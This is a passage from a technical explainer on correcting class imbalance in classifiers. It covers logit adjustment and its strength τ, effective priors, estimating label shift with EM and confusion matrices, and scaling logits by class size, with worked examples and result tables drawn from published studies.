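Besides badly scaled logits, another cause is that the network's effective prior, the one it has learned, can differ from the training frequencies. A τ other than 1 may partly make up for the difference. But because τ is a single number for all classes, it can't correct a network that is overconfident about dogs and underconfident about wolves.

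Results from models with good probabilities fit this account. Collell and colleagues combined the predictions of 100 decision trees, each trained on a random sample with the original class mix, because earlier research had found that such combinations give reliable probabilities. On 36 two-class datasets, they set the threshold at the prior (τ = 1) without tuning it. They then searched thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 to find the best one in hindsight. On average, the untuned threshold's balanced accuracy was only 0.72 percentage points below the best.

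### Choosing τ on a calibration set

One way to choose τ is to fit a temperature first. Engineers run the model on the calibration set, save the logits, find the temperature T that minimises the average cross-entropy, and set τ equal to T. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration in deep learning, proves that this loss is strictly convex in 1/T except in degenerate cases, so it has at most one minimum, which a simple search will find. *Lev-3B* reports a search over 121 values of T between 0.25 and 4, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

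The calibration set for this fit needs the same class mix as the training data, because the uncorrected probabilities reflect that mix. If the calibration set is balanced, engineers can include the log-prior subtraction in the fit and choose the T that minimises the loss of the softmax of z_k / T − log π_k.

The other way to choose τ is to try a range of values and keep the one with the highest balanced accuracy on the calibration set. A grid from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 is a reasonable start, extended upward if the best value is 2. Every trial can reuse the saved logits, so it only requires one subtraction per class and counting the correct predictions. The same grid works for other goals, such as the highest overall accuracy at a stated minimum recall for wolves, if values are compared on that measure instead.

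A direct search can make up for a wrongly estimated prior as well as a wrong temperature, but it is noisier. Balanced accuracy changes only when a picture's predicted class changes, so it moves in steps as τ varies. With three classes and ten wolves in the calibration set, classifying one more wolf correctly raises it by 3.3 percentage points. One wolf is too little evidence for preferring τ = 1.4 to τ = 1. If several neighbouring values do about equally well, one from the middle of the range is safer than the single best, and if the range includes 1, there is little reason to use another value.

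The temperature fit uses the probability of every example, so it gives a steadier estimate from a small set. But if the set has the same class mix as the training data, most of its examples come from head classes, and the fitted temperature mainly reflects the model's calibration on those classes. Once the logits are saved, running both methods takes almost no extra compute, and a large difference between their results suggests that something other than overconfidence is involved.

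### The same offset inside the training loss

Engineers who can still train the model may put the offset into the training loss instead. In the version by Menon and colleagues, training adds τ log π_k to each logit before the softmax and computes cross-entropy as usual. At prediction time, the model picks the class with the largest logit, without the offset.

During training, the sum z_k + log π_k must match the skewed data. The offset log π_k already accounts for the prior, so z_k only has to represent the evidence in the picture. Leaving out the offset when the classifier is used therefore removes the prior from its scores. Menon and colleagues expect this method to give the same result as adjusting the scores after training when the training problem is convex, meaning that training leads to the same best solution from any starting point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem,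 and the offset is likely to lead to a different solution.

Another common training loss, Balanced Softmax, adds the logarithm of each class's example count to that class's score. It is the same method at τ = 1. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) reports 62.9% balanced accuracy for both on an artificially skewed dataset with an imbalance factor of 30.

A model trained in either way should not have its logits adjusted again. Its outputs are already corrected for class frequency, and Menon and colleagues warn that a second correction would distort them. In the worked example, correcting twice would be equivalent to setting τ = 2 and would raise the probability of "wolf" from 63% to 95%. Anyone who wants to adjust a downloaded model's logits therefore needs to know which loss its developers used.

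The choice of strength is much more expensive inside the loss, because every value needs its own training run. Zhu and colleagues searched for the best coefficient in this way, starting with values from 1.0 to 1.3 and extending the range where the trend suggested it. On Places-LT, they reported these results for the test images:

| Coefficient in the loss | Head recall | Medium recall | Tail recall | Average |
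|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 35.5% | 28.9% | 20.4% | 29.6% |
| 1.2 | 35.5% | 29.7% | 23.8% | 30.6% |
| 1.3 | 34.9% | 29.9% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| 1.4 | 33.1% | 29.6% | 26.1% | 30.1% |
| 1.5 | 32.0% | 29.3% | 27.8% | 30.0% |
| 1.6 | 31.2% | 29.7% | 29.4% | 30.2% |

As the coefficient rises from 1.2 to 1.6, the average hardly changes, but tail classes gain more than five points and head classes lose more than four. The coefficient therefore mostly affects how errors are distributed between classes. Zhu and colleagues selected 1.3, which has the best average on these same test images, so its lead of less than a tenth of a point over 1.2 means very little. These coefficients were also used in the training loss, and the best τ for adjusting scores after training may be different.

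### Where the idea came from

Menon and colleagues did not claim to have invented the full-strength correction, which statisticians had used since the 1970s for a related purpose. The political scientists King and Zeng explain that purpose well.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied wars between pairs of countries. Their data had 303,814 records, one for each pair in each year, and only 1,042 of these were wars. Collecting detailed information on every peaceful pair would have wasted most of the budget. They advised researchers to take all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, fit a logistic regression (a simple two-class model), and then correct its constant term. If wars make up a share s of the sample and a share r of the real world, the correction subtracts

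log [((1 − r) / r) × (s / (1 − s))].

This is the target-mix formula for two classes. It usually makes the rare class less probable, whereas correcting a long-tailed classifier makes it more probable. With equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs in the sample, it lowers the logit for war by about 5.7, so a predicted probability of 50% becomes 0.34%. King and Zeng called the method prior correction. They report that epidemiologists usually credit it to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke, and econometricians to a 1977 paper by Manski and Lerman, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

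They also compared prior correction with weighting the examples during fitting. Prior correction uses the data slightly better if the form of the model is right, but weighting can do better if the form is wrong and the sample is large. The caution about accurate probabilities long predates deep learning.

In machine learning, the argument was about thresholds. Provost's 2000 workshop paper, *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, traced much of the trouble with skewed data to standard algorithms' assumptions that accuracy is the goal and that the data in use will resemble the training data. Together, these assumptions lead to a threshold of 50%. Provost wrote that keeping that threshold "may well be a critical mistake", and complained about studies that "solved" imbalance by resampling without checking whether a new threshold would have been enough.

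In 2006, Zhou and Liu extended the idea to neural networks with several classes in *Training Cost-Sensitive Neural Networks with Methods Addressing the Class Imbalance Problem*. They multiplied each output by the total cost of misclassifying that class, which is the same as dividing by the class prior if the costs are inversely proportional to the priors. Across 21 public datasets and one real application, the method did very well on two-class tasks and helped on some tasks with more classes. Resampling often made performance worse when there were many classes.

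Collell and colleagues added the proof for balanced accuracy and a broader test. On the 36 two-class datasets, their method, which combines trees and sets the threshold at the prior, beat trees trained on exactly balanced samples on 26, tied on one and lost on 9. Against SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class, it won on 25 and lost on 11. It was also the only method tested whose recalls for the two classes did not differ significantly. But with only a few trees, resampling did as well or better. On 15 datasets with three to ten classes, their method averaged 78.9% balanced accuracy, against 75.6% for the best rival, but the difference was not statistically significant.

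### Results on deep networks

In 2021, Menon and colleagues applied the method to deep networks and long-tailed image datasets. They trained each network with ordinary cross-entropy, adjusted its logits and measured the balanced error, averaging over five runs. The two CIFAR datasets had an imbalance factor of 100.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Adjusted afterwards, τ = 1 | Adjusted afterwards, best τ | Offset in the loss, τ = 1 |
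|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.2% | 22.6% | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.6% | 58.2% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1% | 49.7% | 49.6% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% | 33.6% |

The untuned correction lowered the error by 3.4 to 4.7 percentage points on every dataset. Tuning τ lowered it by another 3.5 points on CIFAR-10-LT but by less than half a point on each of the others. The gains from tuning may be slightly overstated, because Menon and colleagues describe the tuned τ only as the "best possible value" and mention no separate data for choosing it.

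The untuned correction still helped when a 152-layer network replaced the 50-layer one, lowering the error from 53.3% to 49.3% on ImageNet-LT and from 35.9% to 31.5% on iNaturalist 2018. With more than twice as much training on iNaturalist, it lowered the error from 34.4% to 30.2%. On versions of the CIFAR datasets in which class sizes drop in a single step instead of gradually, it lowered the error from 36.5% to 28.7% with ten classes and from 60.2% to 55.8% with a hundred.

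Five years later, Zhu and colleagues retested the method as one of several baselines, using their own training set-up. Adjusting the logits after training raised average recall from 44.9% to 50.3% on ImageNet-LT, from 22.7% to 29.2% on Places-LT and from 64.7% to 69.5% on iNaturalist 2018. On ImageNet-LT, recall rose from 8.8% to 28.2% for tail classes but fell from 66.0% to 61.4% for head classes.

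They also trained networks with Balanced Softmax, which averaged 51.1%, 29.4% and 69.4% on the same three datasets over five runs. Adjusting afterwards gave a result within one standard deviation of that average on each dataset. Menon and colleagues had found that making the adjustment in the training loss worked slightly better than adjusting afterwards on all four of their datasets, by between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Someone who already has a trained network has to weigh a gain of that size against the computation needed to train it again.

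## Find the prior the model has actually learned, and the one it will meet

The correction for a known class mix, z_k + log q_k − log π_k, requires the class shares in the training data, π, and in the data the classifier will be used on, q. Engineers usually calculate π by counting the training labels, but a network's bias toward a class can be stronger or weaker than those counts imply. They often don't know q because nobody has labelled the new data.

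### Averaging the model's own probabilities

Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, measure a network's bias from its own predictions. They run the trained network over its N training images and average the probability it gives to each class:

m_k = (p_k(x₁) + … + p_k(x_N)) / N.

These averages are the effective prior. They replace the class frequencies in logit adjustment, so the model picks the class with the largest z_k − τ log m_k. The strength τ comes from a search on held-out data.

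Suppose dogs make up 90% of the training images and wolves 1%, but the network's average probability is 93% for dog and 0.5% for wolf. Correcting with the training frequencies raises wolf's score by log 90, or 4.5, relative to dog's, while correcting with the effective prior raises it by log 186, or 5.2. If dog's score is 5 higher than wolf's on some picture, only the correction with the effective prior changes the answer to wolf.

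On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 200, Bhat and colleagues found that the network favoured head classes more, and other classes less, than their frequencies implied. They suggest that overfitting caused this. If the final layer has a trainable constant for each class, cross-entropy is lowest only when each class's average predicted probability on the training images equals its share of the labels. A mismatch on those images therefore means that training stopped early or that something else, such as a penalty on large weights, kept the network from reaching that minimum.

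The average also depends on which images are used. A network that has memorised its training set puts nearly all the probability on each training image's recorded label, so its averages approach the class frequencies even if it is biased on new images. Held-out images avoid this, but they need the same class mix as the training data. On a balanced set, a model that separated the classes perfectly would give every class the same average, and the correction would do nothing.

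### What the theorem proves

Bhat and colleagues call a correction optimal if the corrected probabilities, averaged over the test inputs, equal the class shares of the test data. Their theorem states that this holds for

p_k(x) × (q_k / m_k) × (P(x) / P_test(x)),

where P(x) and P_test(x) describe how common an input is in the training and test data. Averaging over the test data cancels P_test(x). What remains is q_k / m_k times the average of p_k over the training data. That average is m_k by definition, so the result is q_k.

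This proof does not require the classifier to be accurate. Suppose a classifier ignores the picture and always outputs 90% dog, 9% fox and 1% wolf. Those figures are also its effective prior, so correcting it for a balanced test set gives each class an average probability of one third. The corrected classifier meets the definition of optimal but does no better than chance.

The proof also needs the factor P(x) / P_test(x), which nobody can calculate for a photograph. In practice, engineers instead rescale each image's probabilities to add up to 1. This doesn't change which class has the highest probability, but the average probabilities may no longer match the target unless the original ones were accurate. The theorem is a reason to try the method, but engineers can only find out whether it improves accuracy by testing it on labelled images.

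### How much the effective prior adds

Bhat and colleagues compared the two corrections on networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. These are their accuracies on balanced test sets:

| Dataset | Imbalance factor | Uncorrected | Class frequencies | Effective prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 200 | 77.02% | 78.29% | 79.43% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 100 | 82.31% | 83.82% | 84.14% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 91.87% | 92.61% | 92.82% |
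| CIFAR-100-LT | 200 | 43.39% | 48.68% | 49.61% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 47.58% | 52.93% | 53.42% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10 | 64.34% | 65.85% | 65.95% |

The effective prior did better than class frequencies in all six settings, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, correcting with the effective prior gained 5.84 points, compared with 5.35 for class frequencies. That difference equals 49 of the 10,000 test images, and some of it may come from tuning τ, if τ was not tuned the same way for the correction with class frequencies.

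On ImageNet-LT, the effective prior raised accuracy from 48.63% to 53.24%. Recall on few-shot classes rose from 14.9% to 36.0%, while recall on many-shot classes fell from 68.1% to 63.4%. On iNaturalist 2018, accuracy rose from 66.03% to 71.15%, but the bias reversed to favor few-shot classes. Their recall rose from 60.7% to 72.4%, while many-shot recall fell from 76.3% to 67.0%.

### Models already corrected during training

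Subtracting the full log class frequencies from the logits of a model trained with Balanced Softmax corrects it twice, and Bhat and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on ImageNet-LT. Their method can instead remove only the remaining bias. They add the log class frequencies back to the logits, as the training loss did, and average the resulting probabilities over the training images. They then divide each class's average probability by its frequency in the training labels. If the average probability for wolf is 0.5% and wolves make up 1% of the labels, the ratio is one half, so the wolf logit should go up by log 2, or about 0.7.

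A second way to estimate the learned prior is to average the model's ordinary probabilities over balanced held-out images. For a network fine-tuned on ImageNet-LT, the estimate from training images raised accuracy from 53.82% to 54.50%, the estimate from held-out images raised it to 54.38%, and the mean of the two raised it to 54.67%.

The gains varied widely. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance factor of 200, accuracy rose from 80.75% to 85.77% for a fully fine-tuned network and from 77.16% to 81.14% for one with only its final layer retrained. On CIFAR-100-LT at a factor of 100, the same two kinds of network gained 0.02 and 0.12 points. Twelve models trained with other published methods, six on ImageNet-LT and six on iNaturalist, gained between 0.22 and 1.67 points. Loss functions that account for the prior therefore sometimes leave a large bias and sometimes almost none, and checking which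 takes one pass over the data.

Bhat and colleagues also tested skewed class mixes that they knew in advance. In one version of the ImageNet-LT test set, the rarest training classes were the most common, with an imbalance factor of 50. A Balanced Softmax model, which treats all classes as equally common, scored 39.7%. Their fine-tuned network, corrected for the actual mix, scored 51.1%. The gap on the balanced test set was only 2.4 points, so most of the 11.4-point gap on the skewed set came from knowing the mix.

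### Estimating the class mix without labels

The class frequencies in deployment do not affect the best rule for balanced accuracy, but they matter for overall accuracy, for cost-based decisions, and whenever people will rely on the probabilities themselves.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from unlabelled data. Their procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for problems with hidden values, which here are the missing labels. It starts by assuming that the mix in use equals the training mix. It then repeats two steps:

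1. Correct every example's probabilities for the current estimate of the mix, by multiplying each p_k(x) by q_k / π_k and rescaling so that they add up to 1.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new examples, and use these averages as the next estimate of q.

The procedure stops when the estimate no longer changes.

Suppose a model learned to detect a disease from equal numbers of sick and healthy people. It gives every patient a probability of disease of either 0.9 or 0.1, and these probabilities are accurate for the training mix. At a new clinic, it gives 0.9 to 18 of 100 patients and 0.1 to the other 82.

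| Round | Assumed share of sick patients | Corrected probability for the 18 | Corrected probability for the 82 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 24.4% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 0.74 | 0.035 | 16.2% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 0.64 | 0.021 | 13.2% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 0.58 | 0.017 | 11.7% |
| Limit | 10.0% | 0.50 | 0.012 | 10.0% |

The limit fits the data exactly. If 10 of the 100 patients are sick, 9 of them should get the high score, and so should 9 of the 90 healthy patients. A high score at this clinic therefore means a 50% chance of disease, but the uncorrected model gives 90%.

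EM searches for the class mix that makes the new data most probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might stop at a local maximum instead. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) later proved that this cannot happen, because the function EM maximises is concave, so every local maximum is also a global one.

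Saerens and colleagues tested EM on three medical datasets, using small neural networks trained on classes of equal size and test data with a 20:80 mix. EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders. Using the true mix would have given 78.3%, 92.6% and 79.1%, so EM achieved most of the possible gain.

### Working back from the confusion matrix

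An older method estimates the new prior from the model's error rates. In the clinic example, the model flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. If a share d of the new patients is sick, the model should flag a fraction 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) of them. It flagged 18%, which gives d = 10%, the same answer as EM.

With K classes, there is one such equation for each possible answer. The share of new examples that get answer j is the sum, over every class k, of q_k times the rate at which the model gives answer j to examples of class k. Those rates come from a confusion matrix on held-out labelled data, and solving the K equations gives the mix. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, gave error bounds for this method, applied it to neural networks, and traced it to epidemiology in the 1960s.

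The method works with biased or badly calibrated models, but its equations have a unique solution only if the confusion matrix is invertible. A model trained on long-tailed data can easily violate this condition. If it never predicts "wolf", the row for that prediction contains only zeros, and the other predictions may not be enough to work out the number of wolves. Lipton and colleagues suggest filling the matrix with average probabilities instead of counted predictions, since a class's probability can be useful even if it is never the highest. Engineers can also merge wolves with another class and estimate the combined share.

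Sampling noise can also produce impossible answers. If the model had flagged only 5 of the 100 patients, the equation's estimate of the share of sick people would be −6%. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero.

Their error bound shows why rare classes are difficult. The bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the square of the matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. Even for a perfect classifier, that value equals the rarest class's share of the training data. If wolves are the rarest class and make up 1% of the data, the bound includes a factor of 10,000. The actual error may be far smaller, but the calibration set still needs a reasonable number of wolves.

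### Why calibration decides which method works better

EM relies on accurate probabilities. Suppose the clinic's model is overconfident and outputs 0.99 and 0.01 for the same patients instead of 0.9 and 0.1. EM now estimates that 17% of patients are sick, rather than 10%. The confusion-matrix method still gives 10%, because the model flags the same people.

Alexandari and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They drew random class mixes in which a few classes often supplied most of the test images, and measured the squared error in the estimated ratios q_k / π_k. They tried the methods without calibration, after temperature scaling, and after a calibration that fits a temperature and one offset per class. The median errors with 8,000 calibration images were:

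| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix with average probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| Temperature and class offsets | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

Temperature scaling helped EM very little here because it can't remove a bias towards particular classes. With class offsets, EM went from being the worse method to being better by a wide margin.

EM also needs a value for π, the training shares. Alexandari and colleagues recommend using the model's average predictions on held-out data, which is again the effective prior. They prove that this is the only choice for which EM estimates no shift when the class mix has not changed.

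Using the label frequencies as the model's prior, instead of its average predictions, can greatly reduce accuracy. One test used eye photographs graded for diabetic damage and changed the healthy share from 73% to 50%. After temperature scaling, EM raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points with the average predictions but lowered it by about 65 points with the label frequencies. When the calibration included class offsets, both choices gave the same gain of about 4 points.

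*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) found the opposite on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, where counting the labels gave better estimates than averaging the predictions. Those datasets have classes of nearly equal size, unlike the eye photographs, which may explain the disagreement. Fitting an offset for each class during calibration largely removes the need to choose. When the calibration loss is at its minimum, each class's average predicted probability on the calibration set equals its share of the labels, so the two versions of π are the same. This works only if the calibration set has the same class mix as the training set.

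Most of these experiments started from roughly balanced training data. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, trained on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and tested on data with the class sizes shuffled. With a training imbalance factor of 5, the confusion-matrix method estimated the class proportions better than EM, but accuracy was about 68% with both. With a factor of 50 and an equally skewed test set, its estimates were much worse, and accuracy was 45.1%, against 52.9% for EM. The error bound of Lipton and colleagues predicts this weakness. For a model trained on long-tailed data, EM after calibration with class offsets is the safer choice.

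A better estimate of the class mix doesn't always improve classification accuracy. Hu and Barria also proposed an extension of EM that assumes a probability distribution over possible class mixes and updates it along with the estimate. At a training imbalance factor of 10, it cut the estimate's error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, from 0.190 to 0.079, but accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 63.4% for ordinary EM.

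Adapting to a skewed mix can also undo what logit adjustment achieves. In the most extreme mixes tested by Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, adapting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but lowered average recall substantially. They take this as a sign that current methods are unreliable. Some of the drop in recall is expected, because correcting for a mix with very few wolves makes the model answer "wolf" less often.

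### Class mixes that change during use

Before correcting for a new mix, it makes sense to check that the mix has changed. Saerens and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the new data are under the estimated mix and under the training mix. If the mix has not changed, twice the logarithm of that ratio approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. On artificial data with two equal training classes, the test detected every shift of ten points or more in all ten runs and gave no false alarms. The test uses the same probabilities as EM, so a badly calibrated model can cause a false alarm.

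If the mix keeps changing, engineers can estimate it again from the most recent examples. Lipton and colleagues point out that using a longer window of examples makes the estimate less noisy but more outdated. Rare classes make it harder to choose the window's length. If wolves are 1% of the pictures, a window of 1,000 pictures contains about ten of wolves, and chance alone often moves that number by three in either direction.

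The online version of the method by Hu and Barria updates the estimate after every example, so it doesn't need to store a window. One setting controls the size of each update. Larger updates follow a change more quickly but leave more error in the estimate. On CIFAR-100 with a training imbalance factor of 5 and the most skewed test mix, the online version scored 68.1%, compared with 68.3% for the version that uses all the test data at once.

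*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* describes a two-class method that separates the evidence in each input from the mix of classes. If both kinds of error are equally bad and there are 99 dogs for every wolf, the model should answer "wolf" when the evidence favours wolf by more than 99 to 1. If wolves become one in ten, the threshold drops to 9 to 1 and the network doesn't change. The method estimates the current mix by counting the model's own confident answers. Over T examples, its total extra loss compared with a rule that always uses the true mix grows no faster than √(T log T), so the extra loss per example shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the mix changes smoothly and that few inputs lie close to the threshold. Counting the model's own answers is also risky, because a model that misses wolves will underestimate their share and then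 miss more of them.

Assuming a fixed class mix can hurt predictions, whether the assumed mix is balanced or imbalanced. In *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, a 2026 paper on predictions for streams of data, dividing by the training prior helped a model trained on imbalanced CIFAR-10 when the stream became roughly balanced, but hurt it when the stream stayed imbalanced. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses harder streams. In one, each of 50 common classes appears 100 times as often as each of 950 rare classes. In another, that ratio varies over time between 25 to 1 and 250 to 1, and the number of common classes changes with it. A method that assumes equally common classes never matches such a stream, however long the stream runs. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that most methods for adapting image-text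 models during use did not use the class mix, while two that modelled it gained more as the mix became more skewed.

Sometimes no single set of class shares fits every group, even at one moment. A disease may become more common among older patients and stay rare among younger ones, so one overall share would be too low for the first group and too high for the second. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) extends EM to this case by letting the class shares depend on a recorded feature such as age. The model then corrects each patient's probabilities using the shares estimated for their age.

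## Scale the scores instead of shifting them

Logit adjustment adds a fixed amount to each class's logit. Engineers can instead multiply each logit by a fixed factor that is larger for rare classes. Scaling also needs no training and only one number per class, but the two methods can classify the same picture differently, and scaling depends more on how the network learned its weights.

### Two ways to choose the factors

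The overall size of a class's final-layer weights, called their norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the dog weights have a larger norm than the wolf weights, dog logits tend to lie further from zero, and "dog" wins more often. Kang and colleagues, who split training into two stages in 2020, proposed replacing each logit with

z_k / ‖w_k‖^γ,

where ‖w_k‖ is the norm of the weights for class k. At γ = 0 nothing changes, and at γ = 1 every class has weights of the same norm. They called the method τ-norm after their own symbol for the exponent, which has nothing to do with the correction strength τ.

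In the same year, Kim and Kim proposed scaling by class size:

z_k / n_k^γ,

where n_k is the number of training examples in class k. They also kept the norm of every class's weights at 1 during training. Researchers now call this method multiplicative logit adjustment. With 5,000 dogs, 50 wolves and γ = 0.5, the wolf logit gets a factor 10 times as large as the dog logit.

### Where the two corrections disagree

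For those class sizes, full logit adjustment raises the wolf logit by log 100, or about 4.6, relative to the dog logit. The table compares adding this amount to the wolf logit with multiplying the wolf logit by 10. Both leave the dog logit unchanged.

| Dog logit | Wolf logit | Uncorrected answer | Wolf logit plus 4.6 | Answer | Wolf logit times 10 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Dog | 6.6 | Wolf | 20 | Wolf |
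| 8 | 2 | Dog | 6.6 | Dog | 20 | Wolf |
| 3 | −1 | Dog | 3.6 | Wolf | −10 | Dog |
| −2 | −1 | Wolf | 3.6 | Wolf | −10 | Dog |

Logits of 8 for dog and 2 for wolf correspond to odds of about 400 to 1 for dog. The prior accounts for a factor of 100, so the evidence from the picture still favours dog by about 4 to 1, yet scaling the scores makes the prediction wolf.

With logits of 3 and −1, scaling has the opposite problem. A positive factor can't change a logit's sign, so, as Menon and colleagues point out, a rare class with a negative logit can never overtake a class with a positive one, whatever the exponent. When both logits are negative, scaling favours the common class. In the last row, it changes the uncorrected model's answer from "wolf" to the common class.

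Scaling also depends on where zero lies. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it can change the answer after scaling. For example, adding 2 to both logits in the third row gives 5 and 1. The scaled wolf logit is then 10, and the answer becomes "wolf". For the same reason, log-probabilities can't replace logits. They are never positive, so dividing them by a power of class size favours head classes.

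Scaling is more robust than logit adjustment when all the logits are off by the same factor. If an overconfident network's logits are all twice as large as they should be, the scaled logits double too and their order stays the same. Logit adjustment would need a different τ.

Scaling and shifting can rank classes differently, so Menon and colleagues conclude that scaling is not consistent for the balanced error, which means that even a model with perfect probabilities may give wrong answers. In their experiment with two round clouds of points, any amount of weight normalisation hurt performance.

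### Weight norms depend on the optimiser

τ-norm assumes that common classes have larger weight norms. Menon and colleagues tested this by training a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT with two optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates. One was gradient descent with momentum, which moves each weight in proportion to a running average of its gradients. The other was Adam, which also divides each step by a measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been.

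The norms closely followed class frequency in networks trained with momentum, but in those trained with Adam they were either unrelated to frequency or larger for rare classes. The two kinds of network had similar balanced errors, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Dividing by the norm does not help a network whose norms don't increase with class frequency, and may push it further towards head classes.

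A calculation by Zhu and colleagues may help explain the pattern under momentum. They assume, for simplicity, that the network starts by giving every class the same probability and that all features are equal. The first update to a class's weights then increases linearly with the number of examples in that class. Adam's rescaling would weaken that link, but the calculation covers only the start of training.

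Even with momentum, τ-norm needs tuning. These are the balanced errors that Menon and colleagues report:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | τ-norm, γ = 1 | τ-norm, best γ | Logit adjustment, best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.2% | 24.0% | 21.5% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.6% | 58.9% | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% | 49.6% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 38.7% | 48.1% | 34.1% | 33.8% |

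On iNaturalist, making all the norms equal raised the error by more than nine points. With the best exponent, τ-norm came within a point of logit adjustment on three datasets and slightly outperformed it on ImageNet-LT.

Zhu and colleagues found similarly small differences. τ-norm averaged 49.9% recall on ImageNet-LT, 29.7% on Places-LT and 68.8% on iNaturalist, each within a point of the average for logit adjustment. On ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, its tail recall was more than three points higher than logit adjustment's, at 31.4% and 21.5%, and its head recall was lower. They report no repeated runs for either method, so these averages don't show which is better. They object that τ-norm's rescaled weights are often far from the best ones for the features the network has learned.

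### An argument for scaling by class size

Hasegawa and Sato (2025), in *Multiplicative Logit Adjustment Approximates Neural-Collapse-Aware Decision Boundary Adjustment*, give a theoretical reason to scale the scores. Their argument starts from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of all the training images in a class gather at a single point, the class mean. The means are separated by equal angles, each class's weights point towards its mean, and the network picks the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

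The features of new images scatter around the mean, and Hasegawa and Sato derive a lower bound on the probability that they fall within a given angle of it. Ignoring logarithms, the difference between this bound and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_k. Features of new wolves may therefore scatter much more widely than features of new dogs, and a boundary halfway between the two classes would misclassify too many wolves.

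They place the boundary where the sum of the two classes' bounds is largest. If the class means are equally long and the angle between the two sets of weights is ψ, the boundary's angle from the dog weights is

θ_dog = ψ × √n_wolf / (√n_dog + √n_wolf).

With 5,000 dogs, 50 wolves and ψ = 90°, the boundary lies about 8° from the dog weights and 82° from the wolf weights.

Each pair of classes needs its own boundary, so 100 classes need 4,950 boundaries. Scaling has only 100 factors to set, so it can't match them all exactly. For the dog and wolf boundary alone, the exact wolf factor would be about 7 times the dog factor. Hasegawa and Sato simplify the trigonometry with a fraction that is off by at most a factor of 1.57, which gives a ratio of 10 instead. This is the ratio of the square roots of the class sizes, which leads to dividing each logit by n_k^0.5.

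Logit adjustment fits this view less well. A logit here is the length of the feature vector times the cosine of its angle to the class's weights. A fixed shift has a large effect when the feature vector is short and a small one when it is long, so the boundary's angle changes from image to image. Hasegawa and Sato consider this a drawback of shifting. But a short feature vector may indicate an ambiguous image, and under Bayes' rule the prior has the most influence on ambiguous images.

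The proof also needs strong assumptions. The features of every training image must exactly equal their class mean, although skewed data can prevent this neural collapse. Hasegawa and Sato encourage it by fixing the final layer in advance, with weights of equal norm at equal angles, and training only the feature extractor. The approximation needs many classes, because ψ is close to 90° with 100 classes but about 96° with ten. The bound needs reasonably large classes, and is probably not very informative for a class with five images. Finally, the boundary that maximises a lower bound on accuracy need not maximise accuracy itself.

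Nor does the argument support τ-norm. In a final layer whose weights all have the same norm, dividing by the norm changes nothing.

### How class-size scaling performs

Hasegawa and Sato compared the two corrections on networks with this fixed final layer. They used the image datasets and Helena, a tabular dataset with 100 naturally imbalanced classes. The figures are average accuracies over five runs on balanced test sets. The imbalance factor for CIFAR is 100 unless stated otherwise.

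| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Shift, τ = 1 | Shift, tuned | Scale, γ = 0.5 | Scale, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet34 | 47.6% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNeXt50 | 49.4% | 52.4% | 52.2% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, factor 200 | 43.1% | 43.4% | 45.7% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet34 | 76.8% | 79.9% | 79.7% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet-LT, ResNeXt50 | 49.1% | 52.4% | 52.6% | 43.2% | 52.6% |
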